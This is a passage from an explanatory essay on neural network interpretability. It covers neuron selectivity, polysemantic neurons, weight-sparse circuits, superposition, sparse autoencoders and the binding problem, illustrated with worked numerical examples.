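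Gale and colleagues compared several measures of selectivity on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They examined 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers, using 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Unit 1199 in layer fc6 looks like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies on some measures and a terrible one on others.

| Measure | Unit 1199 |
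|---|---|
| Share of the 60 most activating images that show monarchs | 0.98 |
| Mean activity selectivity | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Share of all monarch images that are among those 60 | 0.05 |

In a 2015 study, Bolei Zhou and coauthors called a unit an "object detector" if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most belonged to one category. Unit 1199 meets that standard, since 59 of its top 60 images are monarchs. But the data set contains 1,241 monarch images, so an activation threshold that selects only the top 60 misses 95% of them, and 72 don't activate the unit at all.

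Mean activity selectivity compares the average activation for a category, $\mu_A$, with the average for everything else, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

The unit's average for monarchs is 39.2, so a score of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for other images. That average is low because 596,734 images, or 83% of the total, produce an activation of exactly zero. So many zeros make it easy to miss the roughly 120,000 other images that activate the unit to some degree.

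Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, at whichever threshold makes the difference largest. A score of 0.82 could come from a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. The unit would then fire on roughly 1,100 monarch images and about 57,600 others, so it would be wrong about 98% of the time it fired. Gale and colleagues put the figure above 99%, although by their own counts it should be slightly below that. This is the base-rate problem again. Because informedness doesn't depend on how common monarchs are, a unit can score well on it and still be wrong nearly every time it fires.

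None of the 5,210 units was strictly dedicated to a category. The closest was another monarch unit, but only 8% of monarch images activated it more strongly than every non-monarch image did.

Gale and colleagues also tested artificial images that a separate program generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible. People looked at 100 images per unit and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of people said yes for 59% of the output units, but for less than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers tested. For one hidden unit, people saw dogs in the images and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the category with the highest average activation was "monitor".

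These results are stronger evidence against the label "monarch detector" than against the idea that the unit has any content. Gale and colleagues suggest that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that happens to be more common in monarchs. If that feature were an orange-and-black pattern, many of the "false alarms" would be correct responses. Researchers have to choose a category before they can measure selectivity, so a low score might only mean that they chose the wrong category.

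### Labels from a map of the image

*Network Dissection*, by David Bau and coauthors (2017), tested each unit against more than a thousand concepts instead of guessing categories one at a time. It used 60,000 images in which every pixel had labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, the researchers compared the areas of the images where it was most active with the areas that each concept occupied. They divided the number of pixels in both areas by the number in at least one of them, and counted the unit as a detector for that concept if the result was above 0.04.

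This threshold is low. If a unit's active area and the concept's area each covered 1,000 pixels, they would reach it by sharing only about 77 pixels, since 77 / (2,000 − 77) is 0.04. Gale and colleagues examined the units with the best scores for "bus" in three networks. On average, bus images activated these units more than other images did, but none of the units met Zhou and coauthors' 75% standard, and one unit's top 60 images included no buses.

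Bau and coauthors' method still produced good evidence that something about training lines human concepts up with single units more often than chance would, even though most of the alignments are loose. When they mixed a layer's units together by a random rotation, which keeps all of the layer's information, they found far fewer matches with concepts. If the labels came only from the leniency of the test, the mixtures should have matched concepts about as often.

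### What happens when researchers remove a neuron

Ari Morcos and coauthors (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, deleted units from image classifiers and measured how much accuracy fell. Highly selective units, whose mean activity was much higher for one class than for the others, were no more important to overall accuracy than units with no obvious selectivity. Morcos and coauthors concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

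Overall accuracy is a poor test of a specialised unit, though. Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common categories, and deleting one unit cuts its accuracy on monarchs from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy then falls by only 0.04 percentage points, which would be easy to miss. In a later study by Zhou and coauthors, removing the most selective units tended to reduce accuracy more on the corresponding categories than on others. This result is compatible with the earlier one, and closer to what we would expect if the claim about a monarch neuron were true.

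Selective neurons may be common in trained networks without being necessary for the task, at least when the task is to classify one image at a time. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Morcos trained classifiers with a penalty on selectivity, and in one network they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing any accuracy.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They gave the network no labels showing which reviews were favourable, yet one unit tracked this. A classifier using only that unit labelled 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high value while the network was writing, the reviews came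 out favourable, and a low value made them hostile.

Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest re-examined this "sentiment neuron" in 2019. Removing it from the classifier's inputs barely reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units did better than one that used only the sentiment neuron. They also found that the network's final state depended heavily on the end of a review.

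Donnelly and Roegiest's results show that information about sentiment was spread widely through the network. They leave open whether the network used the neuron, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from a separate classifier rather than from the network as it generated text. Radford and coauthors' intervention is better evidence on that question. The neuron is a plausible sign of sentiment but almost certainly not the only one in that network, so it fails the requirement that recognition of sentiment should depend on it.

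### Neurons that respond to several things

Polysemantic neurons are a more basic problem for the idea that each neuron stands for one thing. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A broader label such as "things with two round shapes near the top" might cover both, but researchers have found many neurons in language models that no single label seems to fit. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has neurons.

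Such neurons are more common in some layers than in others. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes to detect features from a limited number of neurons, and varied that number to see how few were enough. Early layers tended to encode a feature in a combination of neurons that also helped encode other features. Middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to properties of the wider context, such as the language of a passage.

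In 2022, Anthropic tried to reduce the number of polysemantic neurons by changing the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its activation. The share of neurons for which people quickly found a clear interpretation rose from 35% to 60%. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a discussion of this work, notes that the evaluators didn't know which network each neuron came from, but that there were apparently only three evaluators. It also reports a hypothesis that the new rule leaves two tiers of features. Features that line up with a neuron dominate the activations, while others have a large effect only when the dominant ones are absent. If so, neurons could look clearer partly because the other features had become harder to see.

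Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so researchers used language models to label them. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills and coauthors at OpenAI gave GPT-4 passages marked with a neuron's activations and asked it for a short description of the neuron. They then gave GPT-4 only the description, had it predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and scored the description by how well the predictions matched the actual activations. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in the blocks of the 2019 model GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, or about one neuron in 300.

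Even these may be too generous. Jing Huang and coauthors (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked whether neurons were active on all and only the text that their descriptions picked out. A neuron described as responding to years, for instance, should respond to 1066 as well as to 1999, and stay silent for other numbers. They also swapped activations to see whether the neuron affected the model's behaviour in a way that fitted the description. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the predicted kind. (A neuron that works only as part of a group could fail the second check, since they were testing it alone.)

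### Neurons in a circuit

Better descriptions and better ways of selecting neurons have since revived interest in studying individual neurons. Arora and colleagues, who found the small sets of neurons for subject–verb agreement, also traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They estimated each neuron's contribution to the scores of the five leading answers and kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. Each already had an automatically generated description, chosen from 20 candidates because it best enabled a model to predict the neuron's activations.

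The researchers picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer. The descriptions of the "state" neurons may be wrong about their role, other parts of the model may do the same job, or the top answer may be too crude a measure to show a smaller effect.

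One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. Its description was the word "is" in text about state capitals. Across 50 questions of this type, changing its activation could usually switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This comes close to the removal test for a dedicated neuron. But the neuron seems to be related as much to what the model should say next as to anything in the input, so it would be misleading to say that it stands for capitals.

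The neurons also don't match their groups' names exactly. According to their descriptions, one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas. A neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". Such neurons help the model reach "Austin" on this question, but that doesn't show that any of them stands for Dallas or Austin in general. Of the 257 neurons, 234 fall outside the six groups. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

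A small set of neurons can be enough to control a behaviour even if each of them does several other things on other inputs, so their result does not show that the network has grandmother cells.

### Networks trained with few weights

Another approach is to train networks whose neurons have fewer opportunities to mix concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so spreading one concept over many neurons would use up many of the connections available.

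The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits had roughly 16 times fewer connections than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so its components were necessary as well as sufficient.

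The circuit that closes a string of text in Python is simple enough to follow completely, with 12 components and 9 connections. A string has to close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, double or single. An early block has one component that is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. With simplified values, a double mark gives (1, 1), a single mark gives (1, −1), and other text gives (0, 0). At the end of the string, an attention block uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number from it. A copied 1 raises the score for a double mark, and a copied −1 raises the score for a single one.

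Both components are strong candidates for signs, because their activations track something definite and the later block responds to each component in a way that suits what that component tracks. The second is a sign of more than double marks, since its negative values are as useful as its positive ones.

A circuit for nested lists shows how a natural label can be slightly wrong. The model must close a list with one square bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and uses two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues say that the component carrying this average encodes nesting depth, but the average also falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give 0.2 over 10 word-pieces but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 that one open bracket gives over 10. The researchers correctly predicted from this that the model would make mistakes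 on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made mistakes on them too.

One could say that the component stands for nesting depth and misrepresents it in long lists, or that it stands for how frequent open brackets have been and represents that correctly, even in long lists. The experiment explains the model's mistakes very well, but its results fit both descriptions.

Much remains uninterpreted even in these models. The researchers chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because the circuits seemed simple, and each took about a day. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and another 59 components that the researchers left out of their explanation have 1,217 more. Some components have the same interpretation across all the training text, but others don't. In the harder tasks, concepts are often still spread across several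 components that also do other things. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to train a leading model this way.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match what the models compute. Gao and colleagues say that fixing the other components at their averages is an imperfect test. With those components fixed, a circuit might reach the right answer through a different computation from the one the full model uses.

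Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked inside the neurons of these models by testing one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, found the text on which the model's predictions changed most, had a language model write a short rule describing that text, and checked the rule on new text. For a weight to pass, restoring it only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%, and the rule could apply to no more than half of all positions. On their strictest test, 15% of the nonzero weights passed in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same design and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model.

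Most of the weights that remain in sparse models lack a reliable short description. The share of interpretable weights could be higher than measured, because the rules were limited to nearby words and couldn't refer to things like "this phrase is about a person". The rules also describe when a weight matters rather than what it does.

One example is a neuron that is active mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. The weights have separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, along with a few less specific rules, so the obvious label, "digits", leaves out these distinctions. The neuron outputs a single activation, so a later layer that takes input only from this neuron can't distinguish which of those weights produced it.

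## Patterns and directions across many neurons as signs

A later neuron usually takes input from many earlier ones, so it can respond to distinctions that no single earlier activation captures. In the invented example with three animals, only the Irish setter produced the pattern (1, 1, 0), although no neuron was active for the setter alone. If patterns can be signs, a network could have far more signs than neurons. How many it can use depends on which patterns later layers can respond to differently, and on what happens when several features occur together.

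### Local, sparse and distributed codes

A local code gives each item its own neuron. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a distributed code as one in which a pattern of activity over many neurons encodes each item, and each neuron helps encode many items. In a sparse code, which falls between the two, only a few neurons are active for any one item, though each neuron may be active for several items.

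Suppose a layer has 100 neurons that can each be on or off. A local code, which uses one neuron per item, can represent 100 items. A sparse code that turns on exactly three neurons per item can represent 161,700, and a code that allows every pattern can represent 2^100, or about 10^30. In general, n neurons can represent n items with a local code and up to 2^n if every pattern is allowed.

The advantage of the local code is that it can show any set of its items at once, by turning on several neurons. If each of the 2^100 patterns stands for one item, no pattern is left to show that two items are present. Olah (2023), in a note also titled *Distributed Representations*, explains the trade-off by counting available states. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n states, so m on-off neurons can represent at most m such features. They can represent 2^m items only if no two items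 ever occur together.

A sparse code can get some of both benefits. Two items from the three-neuron code turn on up to six neurons, and six neurons contain 20 patterns of three. If the network uses all 161,700 patterns, you can't tell from six active neurons which two items are present. But if it uses only 1,000 of them, chosen at random, then for about nine pairs of items in ten, the active neurons will contain no third pattern in use, so the two items can be identified.

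A count of patterns also leaves out what a later neuron can read from them. Olah compares several codes for coloured shapes, an example he takes from a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes give 16 combinations.

| Code | Neurons | Active for a red circle | How a later neuron can detect red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | The "red circle" neuron | Add the four "red" combinations |
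| Compositional | 8 | The "red" and "circle" neurons | Use the "red" neuron |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary pattern, such as 0110 | Usually impossible in one step |

With the local code, a later neuron can respond to any selection of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. A neuron that reads the compositional code directly can't respond to only that selection, even though the four patterns are distinct. The weights from "black" and "circle" would have to add up to more than its threshold, and so would the weights from "white" and "triangle", so the four weights together would exceed twice the threshold. But for the neuron not to respond to a black triangle or a white circle, the same four weights could total at most twice the threshold. A further layer can solve the problem.

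"Distributed" also has several meanings, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished in 1991, according to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*. Some people used the word for any code that uses many neurons for each item. Ten neurons reserved for setters would qualify, although this is a local code with nine redundant neurons. Van Gelder preferred to call a code distributed to the extent that the same neurons or weights carry several contents. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), calls this "semantic superposition", meaning that a single state stands for many things at once.

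Besides adding capacity, sharing neurons in this way can help a network generalise. Suppose the network with the three animals learns that setters need brushing, by adding 0.5 to the weight from each neuron that is active for setters. The setter's pattern, (1, 1, 0), now adds 1 to the score for "needs brushing". The fox, (1, 0, 1), and the spaniel, (0, 1, 1), each add 0.5, so the network has partly generalised to animals it wasn't taught about. Hinton and colleagues describe the same effect with chimpanzees and gorillas, and note that it counts as interference if the items are unrelated.

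### Coarse coding

Coarse coding is a distributed code in which each neuron responds to a wide range of cases and the combination of active neurons narrows the range. It works well for quantities such as position. Suppose 100 neurons encode the position of a dot in a square one metre across. A local code would assign each neuron one cell of a 10 × 10 grid, so the active neuron would change about 10 times as the dot crossed the square in a straight line.

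If each neuron now has a circular zone with a radius of 10 cm and a random centre, the dot passes through about 20 zones on its way across. The set of active neurons changes each time the dot enters or leaves a zone, which happens about 40 times. Doubling the radius doubles the number of changes to about 80. Larger zones therefore make the pattern of active neurons a more precise guide to the dot's position, even though each neuron alone is a less precise one.

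For n neurons, zones of radius r and a space with k dimensions, Hinton and colleagues calculate that accuracy is proportional to

$$n\,r^{k-1}$$

In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. The local code's accuracy there grows only with the sixth root of the number of neurons, so a million neurons would give just 10 steps along each dimension.

Coarse coding works poorly when two dots are close together, because many zones then contain both. As a rule of thumb, the zones should be about as wide as the usual distance between dots. Coarse coding also works poorly when neighbouring positions require very different responses, since they activate mostly the same neurons. Where it works, each neuron is an index of a broad region, and no single neuron represents the precise position.

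### Three concepts in two neurons

In current research, "superposition" usually has a narrower meaning than it did for van Gelder. It means that a network encodes more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly.

Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, encode whether a passage is in French, whether it is about law and whether it is about music. Each feature that is present adds a vector to the activations. The vector is (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for law and (−0.5, −0.87) for music, so the three are 120 degrees apart.

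A later neuron tests for a feature by computing the reading along the feature's arrow, which is the dot product of the activations and the arrow. For a passage only about law, the law reading is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the French reading is −0.5.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French reading | Law reading | Music reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
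| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| French and law | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| French and music | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Law and music | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has the same activation, −0.5, for law and for music, so it can't distinguish them by itself. But a threshold of 0.25 on each reading correctly identifies any single feature and any pair. It fails only when all three features are present, because their arrows cancel, so a French article on music law produces the same activations as a passage with none of them.

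Partial strengths also cause errors. If French is fully present and law is present at half strength, the law reading is −0.5 + 0.5, or 0, so the later neuron does not respond to law.

Whether these failures matter depends on how often the features coincide. If the three features occur independently and each appears in 5% of passages, all three appear together in one passage in 8,000. If each appears in half of all passages, that rises to one in eight.

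### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks generally encode features in this way, as arrows that add up. If $W_i$ is the arrow for feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, the activations are

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with the sentence "dogs jump". If the arrow for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the arrow for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), the activations for the sentence are (2.6, 1.5). (A plain sum like this loses word order, which makes relations harder to encode.)

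The linear representation hypothesis is only about how features combine once the network has computed them. Computing a feature, such as whether a passage is about law, may take many layers of non-linear processing. Some of the evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. The hypothesis also fits the success of linear probes and the fact that weighted sums make up most of a network's arithmetic. However, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) concede in *Toy Models of Superposition* that whether a code is linear depends on what counts as a feature, and they don't commit to a definition of "feature".

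Their main result is that training can produce superposition. Each input to their small networks was a list of made-up features, $x$. A grid of weights squeezed the list into a smaller number of neurons, $h$, and the same weights then rebuilt the list from those neurons:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\ W^\top h + b)$$

The first equation adds arrows. The second takes dot products, adds a constant to each, and sets negative results to zero. Training reduced the squared differences between $x$ and $x'$, counting errors on some features more heavily than errors on others.

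When five features were always present, a network with two neurons kept the two most important, with their arrows at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it kept all five, with arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the cut-off never superposed features.

The French, law and music example helps explain why. For a passage whose only feature is French, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the cut-off changes the negative readings to 0, which is correct. Without the cut-off, each negative reading would add a squared error of 0.25, for a total of 1.5 across the three passages that have a single feature. Dropping music and putting French and law at right angles would give a total of only 1, all from the music passage. Shorter arrows could bring the triangle's total down to 1, but no lower.

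Even with the cut-off, the triangle is a bad arrangement if features often coincide. Its squared error is 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, while dropping music gives an error of 1 when music is present and 0 otherwise. If the features are independent and equally common, the triangle has the lower average error when each occurs in fewer than about 46% of passages.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 features and 30 neurons. The arrows representing the features tended to form regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and pairs pointing in opposite directions. In smaller experiments, the best arrangement switched suddenly between dropping a feature, superposing it and giving it its own dimension. The researchers suspected that the neat geometry was partly a quirk of these small networks.

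This is very good evidence that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not direct evidence that it occurs in language models. The researchers wrote the list of features themselves and trained the networks to rebuild every item on it. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and one may not exist.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) judge in *From superposition to sparse codes* that recent evidence suggests neural networks encode features in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers spread features over combinations of shared neurons fits this view, but it would also fit some other distributed codes, such as a compositional code in rotated coordinates.

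### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers who study a real network don't know its arrows in advance. They often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on a large collection of the first network's activations. Its encoder turns each list of activations, $x$, into a list, $f$, that is usually much longer and whose entries are mostly zero and never negative. These entries are the autoencoder's latents, and each has its own arrow. The decoder multiplies each latent by its arrow and adds the results to produce a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the main part of the training objective as

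$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S(f)$ is a penalty for using many latents at once, such as the sum of their values, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations from directions unrelated to the network's features.

In the most famous result, from 2024, Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. McCoy and colleagues recount that when researchers increased its activation, the model kept writing about the bridge. According to a passage quoted in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Anthropic based the work on both the linear representation hypothesis and superposition. The experiment showed that the latent's direction could control what the model wrote about,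 but left open whether that direction was one of a fixed set of features that any good method would find.

More recent evidence makes a fixed set look less likely. Part of the problem is the training objective, as the French and law example shows. A passage with both features has the activations (0.5, 0.87). If the autoencoder has arrows for French, law and music, the exact reconstruction with the lowest penalty sets the French and law latents to 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. If it also has a fourth latent with the arrow (0.5, 0.87), setting that latent alone to 1 gives the same activations for a penalty of λ. The objective therefore favors an arrow for "French legal text", even though the network added two separate arrows.

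Leask and colleagues found some evidence of this. They used eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed some information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information that the smaller autoencoder already encoded.

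They also trained autoencoders on the arrows of existing ones to see whether the arrows would break down into simpler parts. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This does not establish that the network itself builds Einstein from those parts, because the procedure might also break down a single, indivisible feature whose arrow pointed roughly the same way as the arrows for related features. But the transplant results alone show that the set of directions depends on the autoencoder size someone chooses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task, and they are unsure whether a uniquely correct set exists.

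The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting values. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In one comparison, autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. The other 70% could still be real features if each run found a different part of a much longer list, but then any single run would give a badly incomplete list.

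Newer evidence suggests that sparse autoencoders have less of an advantage over neurons than researchers had thought. Arora and colleagues also ran their subject–verb agreement test on autoencoder latents. With the better selection method, circuits built from neurons inside the blocks were about as small as those built from latents. Earlier comparisons had used the blocks' outputs instead, which made neurons look worse.

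Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the model's activations. But a small circuit can still have parts that are hard to interpret. The result shows how many components the task needs, but it is weak evidence about whether each component stands for one thing.

### Circles and onions

Some features don't seem to fit along a single direction. In a 2025 paper, Joshua Engels and coauthors reported that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Seven evenly spaced days would be about 51 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The first coordinate alone can't identify every day, since it is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday.

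Arranging the days of the week in a circle makes arithmetic with them easy. To find the day three days after Saturday, you move three steps round the circle to Tuesday. Engels and coauthors intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the results supported the claim that the models use them to answer questions like this.

One could still give each day its own arrow. The dot product with Tuesday's arrow would be 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and lower for other days, so a threshold of 0.8 would pick out Tuesday. Sparse autoencoders do something like this. Leask and colleagues note that a cluster of latents from a GPT-2 autoencoder jointly traces a cycle for the names of the days. But a list of seven separate features leaves out the order of the days, which the arithmetic depends on. The position on the circle is the better candidate for a sign. This revises the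 linear representation hypothesis fairly mildly, because the circle lies in a plane and its points can still add to whatever else the activations encode.

Róbert Csordás and coauthors (2024) found a more serious exception in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. They trained the networks to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks stored the items at different positions using different magnitudes of activation rather than different directions. The researchers called this an "onion" code because reading an inner layer requires removing the outer ones first.

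A made-up example with two letters shows why directions can't do this. Let "a" be the arrow (1, 0) and "b" be (0, 1), and suppose the network stores the first letter at full length and the second at a tenth of that length.

| Sequence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.1 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 0.1 |
| ba | 0.1 | 1 |
| bb | 0 | 1.1 |

A threshold of 0.5 on neuron 1 gives the first letter. The second letter alternates between "a" and "b" as neuron 1 falls from 1.1 to 0, so no single threshold separates the two letters. Adding neuron 2 doesn't help, because its activation is always 1.1 minus neuron 1's. To get the second letter, a later layer has to identify the first letter, subtract that letter's vector, and use what remains.

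The onion code refutes the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features only as directions. But it gives little reason to expect onion codes in large language models. The larger recurrent networks that Csordás and coauthors trained had linear codes, so the onion code may result from having very few neurons.

### Whether a direction is a neuron in other coordinates

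When directions are at right angles, each one is a single neuron described in different coordinates. Suppose the arrow for French is (0.6, 0.8) and the arrow for law is (−0.8, 0.6). Both features are spread across both neurons, but if we turn the axes by about 53 degrees, French becomes (1, 0) and law becomes (0, 1). Olah calls this a trivial kind of distributed code, because the rotation doesn't change the geometry of the arrows.

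Turning or stretching the plane can't put the three arrows for French, law and music all on axes, because two neurons have only two axes. A sparse autoencoder gets around this by adding dimensions. It can turn two activations into three latents, one for each arrow, so that each feature has its own unit in an imagined larger network. Elhage and colleagues similarly describe a network with superposition as a noisy simulation of a larger one. If so, a learned direction is a single-neuron code in that larger network. But the effects of size and random seed suggest that many such larger networks are possible, and perhaps the activations don't determine which one to choose.

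But some coordinates matter to the computation. If the totals in two neurons are (1, −1), the cut-off at zero turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the totals become (1.41, 0), the cut-off changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, which is why the neurons inside a block form a privileged basis. Features don't have to line up with neurons, but random rotations reduced matches with human concepts in image networks, which suggests that some do.

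Vectors for words have no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that we can stretch these vectors as well as rotate them, provided the later weights undo the change. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every arrow in the French, law and music example. The arrow for French becomes (2, 0) and the arrow for law becomes (−1, 0.87), so the angle between them grows from 120 degrees to about 139. If we also halve the later weights on that coordinate, every reading stays the same.

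Angles between arrows therefore aren't always a safe guide to how similar two features are. Many transformers limit this problem by rescaling the whole list to a standard length before a block uses it. Stretching one coordinate would change how that step behaves, but rotating the list would not, and rotation preserves angles. McCoy and colleagues argue more generally that stretching and rotation can make a vector's numbers look meaningless to people, but that the network can still use the vector's structure because its weights can easily undo these changes.

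The choice of coordinates can change what seems to cause what. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a circuit with four on-off inputs and two internal states. State P is on if the first two inputs match, and state Q is on if the last two match. The output is on if P and Q have the same value.

One can also describe this circuit with P and a different state, R, which is on if P and Q have the same value. The output then copies R. The two descriptions contain the same information, since P and R together determine Q. But whether P affects the output depends on what else one holds fixed. Flipping P changes the output if Q is held fixed, but not if R is.

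The same difficulty affects experiments on directions. Adding the French arrow to the activations raises the French reading by 1, but it also lowers the law and music readings by 0.5 each. An experimenter who steers a network toward French therefore also steers it away from law and music, which could cause some of the change in its output. The experimenter could choose a change that leaves the law reading alone, but with only two neurons, that change would lower the music reading by as much as it raised the French reading.

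## Why relations are hard for a single neuron

The order of the features doesn't matter when a passage is in French and about law, but it does in a relation like chasing. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words but describe different events. To handle such sentences, a network has to encode which animals do the chasing as well as which animals are involved.

### The binding problem

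Suppose a layer has one neuron for cats, one for dogs and one for chasing. All three are active whether the cat chases the dog or the dog chases the cat, so they don't encode who chases whom.

1. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same elements.
2. Each neuron's activation depends only on whether its element is present.
3. Both sentences therefore produce the same activations.
4. Later layers have only these activations to work from, so they can't respond differently to the two sentences.

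The binding problem is the task of encoding which element fills which position. In *The correlation theory of brain function*, Christoph von der Malsburg (1981) traced the difficulties of the conventional theory of the brain to a version of this problem. The conventional theory had no way to express relations between active cells, such as that two cells represent parts of the same object.

In a later review, *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, he explains the problem with an example from Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early neural network. A visual system has four neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere in view, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half of the view, and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron detects a square in the upper half by firing when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. This works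 for one object, but a triangle above a square activates all four neurons, so the output neuron fires even though the square is in the lower half. People make similar mistakes when they see a scene too briefly.

Von der Malsburg calls this merging of several objects' features the "superposition catastrophe". It can happen even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, as in Rosenblatt's example.

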